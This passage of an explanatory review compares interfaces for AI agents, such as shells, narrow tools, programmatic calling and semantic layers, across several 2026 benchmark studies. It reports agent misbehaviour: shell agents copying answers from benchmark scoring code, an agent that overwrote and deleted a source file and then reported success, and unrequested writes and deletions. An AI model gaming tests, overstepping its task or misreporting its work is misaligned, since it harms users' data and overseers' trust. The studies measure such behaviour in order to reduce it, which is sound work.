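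In the same study, the shell also outperformed narrow tools with smaller models, but by a smaller margin. Gemma-4-31B, a freely available model, completed 46.1% of tasks with the shell and 23.4% with narrow tools. Qwen-3.6-27B completed 54.5% with the shell and 31.9% with narrow tools. The gap was about 23 points for each, compared with 40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a ready-made tool, a model doesn't have to work out how an API functions, which helps weak models more than strong ones. If the pattern holds, the shell's lead over a fixed catalogue of tools will grow with each new generation of models.

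No interface was dependable. The 330 ServiceNow tasks consist of 33 types with ten variants each, and an agent working unattended should handle all ten. With a shell, Opus did so for 40.6% of the types, even though it completed 79% of individual tasks, and Sonnet did so for only 9.1%. With narrow tools, no model completed all ten variants of any type. A person has to check the work in either case, which reduces the practical value of the shell's extra completions.

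Two features of the experiment probably make narrow tools look worse than they have to be. The researchers used the tool servers without adding tools or fields, because they wanted to test what a company would get off the shelf. They acknowledge that a server with complete fields could narrow the gap. The scoring also did not measure the main expected benefit of narrow tools, which is preventing unrequested changes. It checked that the requested record existed, but not that everything else had stayed the same, so an agent that created the record twice could still pass. The researchers separately audited what the agents wrote and found that such extra changes were rare.

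### A catalogue built for the tasks

Mak and colleagues used two benchmarks in their Microsoft study from September 2026, and one of them, TheAgentCompany, came without a catalogue of tools. It simulates a software company with a chat system, shared files, a code store, a project tracker and 17 coworkers played by GPT-5. In one of its 174 tasks, the agent has to compare résumés in the shared files with hiring requirements that a coworker gives in the chat. The researchers wrote 60 narrow tools for the benchmark, 54 for the company's services and six for files in the agent's workspace.

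Their other benchmark, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. The researchers kept its 20 existing tools for documents, mail and similar applications.

The experiments tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with five interfaces: narrow tools, programmatic tool calling, a shell, a shell alongside the narrow tools, and a shell with a folder where the agent could save its own tools for later tasks. The score on TheAgentCompany gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints. The score on APEX-Agents is the share of criteria that a language model judges to be met. Average cost per task is in brackets.

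| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | 44.9% ($1.20) | 45.3% ($0.66) | 41.1% ($0.73) | 39.8% ($0.52) |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% ($0.64) | 45.1% ($0.54) | 40.1% ($0.61) | 37.8% ($0.48) |
| Shell | 69.4% ($0.37) | 67.1% ($0.56) | 48.5% ($0.48) | 44.6% ($0.40) |
| Shell and narrow tools | 67.2% ($0.55) | 66.3% ($0.60) | 47.2% ($0.60) | 45.5% ($0.42) |
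| Shell and self-made tools | 67.1% ($0.35) | 66.4% ($0.61) | 46.9% ($0.50) | 45.9% ($0.44) |

On TheAgentCompany, agents with a shell scored higher than agents with narrow tools, by 24.5 points with Opus and 21.8 with GPT-5.5. Agents with a shell completely solved about half of the tasks, compared with about a quarter for agents with narrow tools. On APEX-Agents, the shell's lead was only 7.4 points with Opus and 4.8 with GPT-5.5. The shell was also cheaper with both models on both benchmarks, partly because one command can do several things. On TheAgentCompany, 16% of the calls made by agents with narrow tools exactly repeated an earlier call, compared with 0.3% for agents with a shell.

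The shell's lead was also more consistent on TheAgentCompany than on APEX-Agents. Mak and colleagues compared the same model on the same task with each interface. On TheAgentCompany, the shell scored higher in 161 cases and lower in only 15, with 172 ties. On APEX-Agents, it scored higher in 220 cases and lower in 144, with 596 ties. A bank or law firm that chose the shell because of the APEX-Agents result would get a modest average gain but worse work on a fair number of tasks.

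Either giving the shell agents the narrow tools as well or letting them save tools of their own made no detectable difference to their scores. Adding narrow tools to a shell therefore doesn't seem to help the agent complete more work, and it doesn't make the agent safer.

It is less clear why even agents with a purpose-built catalogue did so much worse than shell agents on TheAgentCompany, because the researchers didn't repeat the comparison on only the tasks that the tools could do. Their list of tools suggests that coverage was again a large part of the problem. The six workspace tools read, list and write files, but none of them runs a program. An agent that has fixed a bug can save the new code to the repository, but it can't run the tests first. The shell's lead was greatest on software-engineering tasks. Narrow-tool agents failed mostly because they delivered incomplete work or met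 an obstacle in their environment or access. Shell agents also wrote themselves some tools that the catalogue lacked, including one that reads the text in scanned PDFs.

The smaller loss on APEX-Agents fits the pattern from ERPNext, because most of the APEX-Agents tools are broad. A single `sheets` tool, for example, accepts many different actions on a spreadsheet. But the tasks also differ. Agents failed the APEX-Agents tasks mainly by overlooking a requirement, misapplying a professional rule or getting a number wrong, whichever of the five interfaces they used. Shell access doesn't help an agent that misunderstands a contract, and corporate law showed the smallest differences between interfaces of any field. The experiment can't separate the effect of broader tools from that of harder judgements.

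The researchers wrote the 60 tools knowing what the tasks were, which ought to favour narrow tools, since a real company has to guess what its staff will ask for. But a real company can also review the failures each month and add tools that would have prevented them, whereas the experiment tested one fixed catalogue, so the result is perhaps best seen as the loss in a catalogue's first version. A tool that runs the project's tests, for instance, would be simple to add, but it would also execute whatever code the agent had just written and so bring back much of a shell's risk.

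The shell also let agents cheat. While developing the experiment, Mak and colleagues saw shell agents copy answers from the benchmark's public scoring programs, or read the files that define the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. For the reported runs, the researchers blocked access to the public code and encrypted the files. If the agents found other shortcuts that nobody noticed, the shell's scores on TheAgentCompany are somewhat too high. A company that tries to restrict a shell after giving agents access to it also has to close such routes one at a time.

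As in ServiceNow's study, the scores reflect the results each task requested. An agent that produced the right spreadsheet but also overwrote a colleague's file could get full marks, unless one of the criteria mentioned that file. The experiments therefore measure how much narrow tools reduce task completion much better than they measure how much damage those tools prevent.

### Programs that call only narrow tools

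With programmatic tool calling, the agent can write programs but can act only through the tool catalogue. In Microsoft's experiment, this reduced costs but did little to improve the quality of the work. Compared with direct calls to the same tools, the score rose by 8 points for Opus on TheAgentCompany and stayed level or fell slightly in the other three comparisons. Averaged over both models, the score rose by 3.5 points on TheAgentCompany and fell by 1.5 on APEX-Agents, a drop within the margin of error. The shell still scored 21 points higher on TheAgentCompany and 8 points higher on APEX-Agents.

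Opus used 57% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) on TheAgentCompany, and its cost per task fell from $1.20 to $0.64. On APEX-Agents, costs fell by 8% to 16%. These savings arise because a program can read a long result and return only the relevant part, so the model doesn't have to process the rest again on every later turn.

Completion hardly improved because the agent still has only the catalogue's operations and fields, even when it writes programs, and most of the loss in ServiceNow's experiment came from ones the catalogue lacked. Writing programs also introduced errors. On TheAgentCompany, 65% of the agents' program runs reported success, compared with 93% of direct calls. A typical program made only two catalogue calls, so the agents weren't batching much work.

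Anthropic reports a similar pattern from internal tests. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. On τ²-bench, a test of customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, scores stayed the same but costs rose by about 8%, because each turn needs only one or two calls, which leaves little for a program to combine. The clearest improvement was in web research, where an agent has to sift many long results. Performance there rose by an average of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. Anthropic sells the feature, but it advises customers against using it when, for example, the model has to think about each result before making the next call.

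*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test from the consulting firm PwC, in which 14 models answered 309 questions from a standard test of function calling. For 11 of the models, programmatic calling matched direct calls or beat them by up to 10.6 points. The other three, all older or smaller OpenAI models, did 20 to 27 points worse with programmatic calling because they typed the code for a line break where they needed an actual line break, so their programs wouldn't run. Across all 14 models, direct calls averaged slightly higher, at 78.6% against 77.0%.

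These numbers measure only whether a model can write the correct calls, not whether an agent can finish a job with them, because the test's tools only return the arguments they receive. The programs also ran in an ordinary shell, so the study doesn't test the restriction that makes programmatic calling attractive for security.

However, it also found that when a question required many direct calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 reliably produced all of them only up to 70. At 72 it sometimes left some out, and at 100 it never produced the full set. With a program, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 either way. A manager who wants to archive a hundred accounts may therefore get a better result from programmatic calling than from direct calls, even though both use the same `archive_customer` tool. Programmatic calling also lets an agent archive the wrong hundred accounts in one step, so a developer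 who turns it on has more reason to set a cap.

### When to use each interface

Mak and colleagues advise companies to use a shell alone where they can isolate arbitrary code, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue. They also suggest testing the interfaces on the company's own tasks, with permissions and human review held constant, and choosing the simplest one that meets its requirements for quality, cost and permissions.

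The first half of the advice follows from the scores, but its condition is hard to meet for business software. Isolation can protect the machine that runs the commands, but an agent that updates customer records needs a connection to them, so one bad request could still destroy the customer table however well the shell is isolated. The shell's advantage in these experiments therefore applies most directly to work that an agent can do on copies, such as analysing spreadsheets or testing code, where isolation contains most of the damage.

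The second half holds for jobs with many calls or long results. For short sequences of calls, direct calls appear to be cheaper and just as accurate, based on Anthropic's figures. In either case, a company with a fixed catalogue should expect to gain more from improving the catalogue than from changing how the agent calls it. ServiceNow's results suggest starting with adding the operations that users request most often and that do little harm, and letting each tool accept every field that is safe to set. If these changes reduced the loss from 35 points to the roughly 10 that agents lost on ERPNext, the break-even value in the worked example would be about three and a half times as high, as long as the new tools kept the same cap.

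Neither team tested a catalogue that had been improved this way over several rounds. Microsoft's five interfaces also leave out the generic API tool, which matched the shell in ServiceNow's experiment at a fraction of the cost. For a company that wants to keep agents off its machines but trusts its platform's permissions, that tool may be a better choice than either interface the Microsoft team recommends.

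## Experiments on coding and database questions: where structure helps and where it does not

Coding agents nearly always have a shell because they need to run the programs they write. Most experiments on them therefore compare a shell alone with a shell plus structured tools, such as a command that replaces specified lines of a file. These experiments can test whether structure helps an agent work, but not whether it prevents harm, because the agent can bypass the structured tools by using the shell. Experiments on answering questions about data cover a wider range of interfaces, including raw SQL access and a narrow interface without a shell.

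### From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent

In 2024, coding agents did better with a purpose-built interface than with a shell alone. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 300 bug reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from open-source Python projects. A bug counted as fixed if the project's tests passed after the agent's changes. With GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models, an agent with only a shell fixed 11.0% of the bugs, or 7.3% if its prompt lacked a worked example. The same model fixed 18.0% with SWE-agent, the researchers' own interface, at a slightly higher cost.

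SWE-agent keeps the shell and adds commands for searching, viewing and editing files. To edit a file, the agent gives the range of lines to replace and the new text. A linter then checks the edited file for mistakes. If the edit has introduced a serious one, such as an unmatched bracket, the software discards the edit and shows the agent the error. In a plain shell, the agent has to rewrite the whole file or use a search-and-replace program such as `sed`, and neither checks the result for mistakes.

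The researchers changed one part of the interface at a time to see which parts mattered.

| Change to SWE-agent | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |

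The edit command made the largest difference. The linter added three points, but that is only nine bugs, so its effect is less certain. A badly designed tool can be worse than none, even when the agent is free to ignore it. Agents fixed fewer bugs with a search tool that showed results one at a time, as many programs for people do, than with no search commands. They stepped through every match until they ran out of money or space in their prompt.

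About a year later, the same group released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the bash shell. According to its project page, its core is about 100 lines of Python, and with Gemini 3 Pro it fixes 74% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench bugs that people have checked. The developers write that they put a lot of emphasis on special tools in 2024, and that more capable models have made much of this unnecessary.

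The main change is that models have become better at editing code and recovering from mistakes. On the full benchmark of 2,294 bugs, GPT-4 Turbo made at least one failed edit in more than half of its attempts to fix a bug, even with SWE-agent's edit command. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Companies have since trained their models heavily to work as agents, and newer models make far fewer such errors.

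The 74% score shows that a modern model can do well without the tools. The rise from 18% doesn't measure how much the tools helped, because both the model and the set of bugs changed. Testing whether the same model would do better with the tools would require changing only the interface.

### Consistency across repeated attempts

In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) at Purdue University, Microsoft Research and the University of Chicago compared six interfaces designed to present actions differently but give the agent roughly the same power. Three models attempted each of 65 bug reports ten times with each interface, for a total of 11,700 attempts.

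| Interface | What the agent could use |
|---|---|
| Shell only | bash |
| Atomic tools | bash, plus tools to search, view a file, replace text and create a file |
| Natural-language search | bash, plus a helper agent that searches the code for whatever the agent describes |
| Python | Any Python program, but no bash |
| Hypothesis tracker | bash, plus a tool for recording possible explanations of the bug |
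| Scratchpad | bash, plus a tool for writing notes |

Unlike programmatic tool calling, the Python interface lets the agent's program do anything that a shell command can.

Each model's success rate was similar with all six interfaces. Microsoft similarly found that adding narrow tools to a shell made no detectable difference to scores on office tasks. But the atomic tools made agents more consistent, which matters to companies that want to leave agents unattended.

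Xu and colleagues measured consistency with *pass^k*, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, then

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. An agent that fixes a bug in eight of ten attempts has a pass^5 of 56 ÷ 252, or 0.22, even though its success rate is 80%. The score for a set of bugs is the average of their individual scores.

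Agents with the same success rate can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose an erratic agent fixes each of two bugs in five of ten attempts, while a steady agent always fixes one of them and never fixes the other. Both succeed half the time, but the erratic agent's pass^5 is 0.004 and the steady agent's is 0.5. The steady agent is more useful to a company, which can learn what kind of bug to give it.

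| Model | pass^5, shell only | pass^5, atomic tools | pass^9, shell only | pass^9, atomic tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.046 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.094 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.266 | 0.280 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.252 | 0.283 |

Atomic tools were the only addition that raised consistency for all three models. Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest, gained the most. Its pass^9 rose to 4.7 times the shell-only figure, the equivalent of reliably fixing four or five more of the 65 bugs. The two stronger models improved by the equivalent of one or two bugs, which is modest for four extra tools.

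The result for Qwen3Coder-30B looks reliable. When the researchers ran 30 attempts per bug instead of ten, the gains for this model and Kimi K2.5 hardly changed. They also tested both models on other bugs, new features and debugging tasks. Averaged over these and the original bugs, atomic tools raised pass^5 by 9.5 percentage points for Qwen3Coder-30B and 2.5 for Kimi K2.5.

The greater consistency probably comes from the tools preventing small errors, much as SWE-agent's edit command did. With only a shell, Qwen3Coder-30B made 3.11 errors per attempt when interacting with the environment. Atomic tools cut its broken edits from 1.64 per attempt to 0.19 and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Errors such as naming a file that doesn't exist rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the tools report mistakes that go unreported in a shell. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made only 0.35 and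 0.54 errors per attempt with the shell, so the tools had few errors to prevent. The researchers didn't directly test whether fewer errors caused the greater consistency.

With atomic tools, Qwen3Coder-30B used 32% fewer input tokens, but the two stronger models used 20% more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.5 operations per shell command, whereas an atomic tool performs one per call, so the same work takes more turns. The Python interface cut the number of steps by 28% to 40% because it encourages agents to do several things in one program, but it also lowered Qwen3Coder-30B's pass^5 from 0.046 to 0.016.

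The other three interfaces had less effect. With natural-language search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 64% of the files relevant to a fix, up from 58%, but it also read more irrelevant files, and its fixes were hardly more varied. Agents rarely used the hypothesis tracker to compare explanations, and their scratchpad notes mostly repeated reasoning they would have written anyway.

### How the effect depends on the model

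If structured tools mainly make up for a model's weaknesses, removing them should hurt weak models but not strong ones. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, using three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and Mistral Medium 3.5. Each agent had either bash alone or bash with seven other tools, including ones to read, search and edit files. The agents tried to fix the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and complete the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average cost per task.

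| Model | SWE-bench Verified, tools and shell | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, tools and shell | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
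| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

The three Nemotron models fit the prediction well. With only a shell instead of the tools, the smallest lost most of its successes, the middle one did slightly worse, and the largest did slightly better, at about half the cost on SWE-bench Verified. On that benchmark, the differences are statistically significant for every model except the middle Nemotron. Terminal-Bench has so few tasks that only the smallest model's difference is significant. Mistral, for example, solved six more tasks on it with the shell than with the tools.

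Mistral doesn't fit the prediction on SWE-bench Verified. With tools, it fixed more bugs than the largest Nemotron, but its score fell 23 points without them. Almost a third of its shell-only attempts ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2% of its attempts with tools. A model's overall strength is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it can work with a shell alone, and its habits matter too. With all the tools available, Mistral used bash for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-bench Verified.

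Habit also explains much of the smallest model's worse performance with only a shell. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only attempts ended after it tried to call tools that weren't available. It had apparently learned those calls in training and kept making them instead of writing shell commands. Structured tools may therefore help partly because they match what a model was trained to do, which can change with each new version.

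Fan and colleagues also examined how the agents edited code on SWE-bench Verified. They counted how often an agent changed a file it had already edited, and measured the largest single edit in each attempt.

| Model | Repeat edits per task, tools and shell | Repeat edits per task, shell only | Median largest edit, tools and shell | Median largest edit, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 3.3 | 0.4 | 26 lines | 13 lines |
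| Nemotron-3 120B | 2.8 | 2.2 | 22 lines | 24 lines |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 18 lines | 54 lines |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 87 lines | 68 lines |

All four models made fewer repeat edits with only a shell, but only the largest Nemotron's edits clearly grew in size. That model seems to have done more work with each command, which would explain its lower cost. For the smallest model and Mistral, the drop in repeat edits is probably a bad sign, since many of their attempts stopped early. One drawback of larger edits is that a person who approves each change has more to read at once.

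The experiment compares two whole interfaces, so it can't isolate the effect of any one tool. The file tools refused to change a file that the agent hadn't read, and they checked Python code automatically after each edit. Removing the tools also removed those checks. The researchers ran each task only once with each interface, so they couldn't measure consistency.

More tools don't necessarily help, even when a model uses tools well. GitHub reports that it cut the default tools of its Copilot coding agent from 40 to 13 and raised success on coding benchmarks by two to five percentage points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the same time, it introduced two systems for choosing which tools to show, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement.

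### Questions about data

Qu's *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* describes d0, an agent that the web hosting company Vercel uses to turn its employees' questions about data into SQL queries. d0 originally had 17 tools, including ones that searched a catalogue of the company's data, planned a query and checked its syntax. Vercel replaced them with two. One runs bash commands in a sandbox that contains files describing the data, and the other, `ExecuteSQL`, runs the finished query.

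Success rose from 80% to 100%, and the average time per query fell from 275 seconds to 77. But Vercel tested only five queries, so the higher success rate reflects just one more successful query. The reported step counts are also inconsistent. Qu says the old agent averaged about 12 steps per query and took 100 on its worst, but one 100-step query among five would make the average at least 20. The test is a reasonable basis for Vercel's decision about d0 but weak evidence about agents in general. Vercel also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the sandbox in which d0 runs its commands.

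Bash replaced the tools that helped Vercel's old agent find out what to ask the database. It did not replace SQL, which the agent already ran through `ExecuteSQL`. Bash worked because the descriptions of the data were clear, well-organised text files, which a model can search and read by itself. Qu warns that a company with badly documented data would only get wrong queries faster.

*Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026), from Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI applications, compared three agents. They answered questions about bug reports and proposed code changes on GitHub, such as how many open reports mention security. One agent sent SQL queries to a database. The other two had the same information in about 68,000 files, and one used bash while the other used simple tools for searching and reading files.

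| Interface | Correct answers | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Bash | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File tools | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

These first-run results exaggerate bash's weakness. Some commands timed out because the bash software was slow at handling so many files, and five of the expected answers were ambiguous or wrong. After engineers from Vercel helped correct the test, the gap "narrowed significantly", according to Goyal, who gives no new percentages in the text. An agent with both bash and the database then did best. It checked its SQL results by searching the files and consistently answered every question correctly, but it used about twice as many tokens as the agent with SQL alone, which occasionally made mistakes.

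Braintrust's test compares ways of storing data as much as it compares tools. A database can count the open reports that mention security in one statement, because it stores each report's status and text in known columns. The bash agent had to open thousands of files and work out their structure. With access to the database from its shell, it could have sent the same SQL as the other agent. The test therefore supports keeping records in a database, but it gives little reason to take away the shell. Braintrust also had an interest in the outcome, since Goyal concludes that the most important lesson is the value of detailed testing, which the company sells.

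Neither company tested a narrow interface to a database. Ganz and Perigaud (2026) did, in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. A *semantic layer* lists business figures, such as the total value of claims, and the ways users may group or filter them. The agent picks from the list, and ordinary software writes the SQL. The layer is close to a catalogue of narrow tools for reading data. The test had 11 questions about an insurance company's 15 tables, and each agent answered every question 20 times.

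| Questions | Raw SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Raw SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Semantic layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Semantic layer, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that the layer covered | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Three that it didn't cover | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| All 11, after adding three tables | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

The semantic layer did very well on the questions it covered, but it could not answer three of the 11. The testers asked a language model to write as few new tables as possible that would let the layer answer every question. Three were enough, each joining data that had been spread over several tables. The new tables also raised the accuracy of the agents that wrote their own SQL by 20 to 26 points. Those agents still trailed the semantic layer by 8 to 16 points, but this gap was smaller than their gain, so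 for these questions tidying the data mattered more than the choice of interface.

When the semantic layer can't answer a question, the user gets an error message, whereas a faulty SQL query often returns a plausible but wrong number. For a figure that goes into a company's accounts, this may matter more than the difference in accuracy. The test probably overstates how well the layer works, because its makers already had the 11 questions when they extended it. The test also overstates how well raw SQL works in one respect, because those agents had a description of every table in their prompts, which isn't practical for a large database.

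### What the structure restricts

Structure seems to help an agent when it fits the data or packages a common step that the model tends to get wrong. SQL suits questions about thousands of similar records, and an edit command helps a model that often breaks code when it edits through a shell. A strong model gains less from such packaging and may take more turns because of it. Structure fails when it leaves out something the task needs, as the semantic layer did with three questions and the ready-made catalogues did on office tasks.

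None of this makes an agent safer unless the structure also prevents some actions. Raw SQL has a strict syntax, but only the login's permissions limit what it can do. If Braintrust's SQL agent had used a login with write access, the same tool that answered every question correctly could have deleted all the bug reports in one short statement. Vercel addressed this risk through the credential. It says d0 queries its data warehouse through a read-only schema, so a bad query can reveal data but not destroy it.

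Structured tools don't prevent any action if the agent also has a shell. SWE-agent's edit command discards code with broken syntax, but the agent can write the same code to the same file through the shell. The command is still enough for accidental errors, because a model that makes one will try to correct it. It isn't enough to stop a model that follows an attacker's planted instruction or persists in the wrong action.

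A restricted interface can still improve an agent's answers. In Braintrust's first run, the agent with simple file tools answered more questions correctly than the one with bash, though the slow bash software may explain part of that lead. The semantic layer did better than raw SQL on the questions it covered, and an agent that has only this layer can read the figures it lists but cannot change a record. Ganz and Perigaud recommend the layer for important figures, with raw SQL as a fallback for questions it doesn't cover. With that fallback, the agent can run any statement its login allows, even for questions the layer could have answered.

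## Experiments on unwanted actions: whether narrower tools make agents safer

According to the security argument, narrow tools reduce the maximum damage an agent can do. Experiments are needed to show how often agents cause damage in practice and whether narrower tools reduce it. A few measure the difference by giving the same model a broader and a narrower interface. Others only observe agents that all have a shell, or test a single narrow tool.

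Some experiments count attempted unwanted actions, including those the software refused, while others count only changes that took effect. Few grade how serious each change was, so a stray test file can count as much as a deleted source file.

### Unrequested changes to business records

Bechard and colleagues, whose shell agents completed about twice as many business-software tasks as their narrow-tool agents, also checked both groups for unrequested changes. They searched the logs of 2,911 shell runs and 2,914 narrow-tool runs for every *write*, meaning a request to create, change or delete something on the platform.

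Shell agents sent at least one write on 73.0% of tasks, compared with 47.4% for narrow-tool agents. Shell agents also averaged more writes per task, 3.30 compared with 1.23. Much of this was repetition, because the platform refused 31% of the shell agents' writes and only 2% of the narrow-tool agents'. Excluding refused writes, the averages were about 2.3 and 1.2 per task. Since the shell agents completed twice as many tasks, both groups made roughly three accepted writes per completed task. The shell agents seem to have changed more records mainly because they got more work done.

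Tasks that only asked for information are a better test, since any write on them was unrequested. Shell agents attempted a write in 9 of 465 such runs (1.9%), and narrow-tool agents did so in 2 of 466 (0.4%). The difference favours narrow tools, but the counts are small. If the interface made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time. The runs aren't independent either, because four models attempted the same tasks. On one GitLab task, the user only wanted to read the token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace it, so one misunderstood task can account for several of the eleven cases.

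The researchers also looked for duplicates in 200 ServiceNow runs where the task was to create one record. Shell agents created a duplicate in two of these runs, and the scoring program counted one of those runs as a success. Narrow-tool agents never created a duplicate, but they completed only 2% of these tasks, so they had few chances to.

All of these figures come from the requests that agents sent, not from a comparison of the platform before and after, so they measure attempted changes better than harm. Each unintended write in this test affected one record, but on a company's own platform a changed record can trigger automatic rules that change others. The catalogue also included a tool that could run general code on the server. The audit therefore gives weak evidence that a catalogue reduces unrequested changes, and it can't show how much a catalogue of only narrow tools would reduce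 them.

### Purpose-built tools for coding agents

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether narrower tools reduce unwanted changes by coding agents. Its tasks come from 115 open-source projects and fall into three groups: writing a missing function, moving or deleting files, and running or testing a function. An agent asked to run a function should read the relevant files, run the code and report the result. One agent instead overwrote one of the project's source files with dummy content, ran the function, deleted the file while cleaning up, and reported success.

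The main test of remedies used 1,000 tasks, two open-source agent programs called smolagents and OpenHands, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that is much weaker than the best current ones. The researchers compared the unmodified agents with four alternatives:

- **Written rules** in the prompt told the agent, for example, to limit changes to what the task requires.
- **Five narrow tools** let the agent find the files that refer to a function, list a file's imports, copy out a function, replace a function's body, or remove a function.
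- **Code-Kit**, the researchers' own system, used a second model to pick only the rules and tools that each task needed.
- **File policies** made the software refuse operations that a type of task shouldn't need. An agent that had to run a function, for instance, could not change or delete any file. The researchers enforced these policies with an existing system called Progent.

The table gives the share of runs with each problem, averaged over the three groups of tasks.

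| Agent and remedy | Created an unrequested file | Changed an unrelated file | Deleted a file without being asked | Changed the environment | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, no remedy | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% | 6.5% | 32.1% |
| smolagents, written rules | 7.6% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 44.0% |
| smolagents, five narrow tools | 2.3% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 52.6% |
| smolagents, Code-Kit | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 7.4% | 23.9% |
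| smolagents, file policies | – | – | – | 2.5% | 29.0% |
| OpenHands, no remedy | 6.4% | 15.2% | 7.0% | 26.2% | 40.1% |
| OpenHands, written rules | 7.2% | 10.7% | 4.5% | 17.6% | 46.9% |
| OpenHands, five narrow tools | 8.1% | 11.8% | 5.7% | 18.4% | 38.8% |
| OpenHands, Code-Kit | 2.2% | 10.1% | 4.4% | 16.4% | 24.8% |
| OpenHands, file policies | – | – | – | 12.2% | 30.1% |

Do and colleagues report that Code-Kit cut average misbehaviour by 52% with smolagents and 32% with OpenHands. Two of the eleven measures in that average, which count failed tasks and runs in which the agent read too few or too many files, account for about half of the improvement. Unwanted changes also fell, but not evenly. With Code-Kit, for example, smolagents almost stopped creating unrequested files but changed its environment slightly more often than without it.

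Written rules gave mixed results and raised the share of failed tasks for both agents. Giving smolagents all five tools reduced every kind of unwanted change but raised failures from 32% to 53%. Some of that reduction may have come from agents getting stuck before they could do harm. The researchers attribute the failures to choice overload, since agents sometimes picked a tool meant for another kind of task. When Code-Kit chose the tools, failures fell below the original level.

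Narrower tools made agents both more careful and more successful on these tasks, whereas on office tasks agents completed much less work with them. The researchers had designed the five tools here for the operations in their own benchmark. The agents also kept general ways of acting, including the ordinary file editor and the shell in OpenHands, so they could still do whatever the five tools didn't cover. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether agents with good narrow tools use riskier ones less, and only the file policies test what happens when software forbids an action.

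### Limits on files and limits on operations

One measure in the same experiment separates the effect of a narrow tool from that of a file permission. Agents writing a missing function were supposed to leave its existing written description unchanged. Without a remedy, smolagents altered the description in 13.8% of runs and OpenHands in 20.2%.

File policies made little difference, with rates of 12.0% and 22.2%. The agent needed permission to edit the file, and the policy covered the whole file. The tool that replaces a function's body leaves the description unchanged, and with Code-Kit the rates fell to zero for smolagents and 4.0% for OpenHands. The remaining OpenHands cases presumably came through its general editor or shell. Smolagents acts by writing Python programs, but its software blocks Python's usual file-writing commands, so it relied more on the tools the researchers supplied.

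This is the study's clearest evidence for narrowing each operation. A narrow tool can limit an agent to changing one part of a file or database table, provided the agent has no other way to edit that file or table. A permission on the file or table can keep the agent out, but it can't restrict the agent's changes to one part.

The file policies prevent the operations they forbid, so the researchers don't report how often agents performed those operations. The policies also didn't reduce task success. Failures fell from 32% to 29% with smolagents and from 40% to 30% with OpenHands. But the researchers wrote a suitable policy for each type of task by hand. A company would have to identify the type of each request before the agent started, and a wrong guess could block legitimate work or permit too much.

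Neither remedy can stop an agent from choosing the wrong permitted action. In one type of task, the agent had to find and delete the file that didn't belong in a folder, so it needed permission to delete files. Across all the tasks on moving and deleting files, smolagents with Code-Kit still deleted files it shouldn't have in 7.0% of runs, and OpenHands with Code-Kit did so in 12.5%.

### Tasks that require running code

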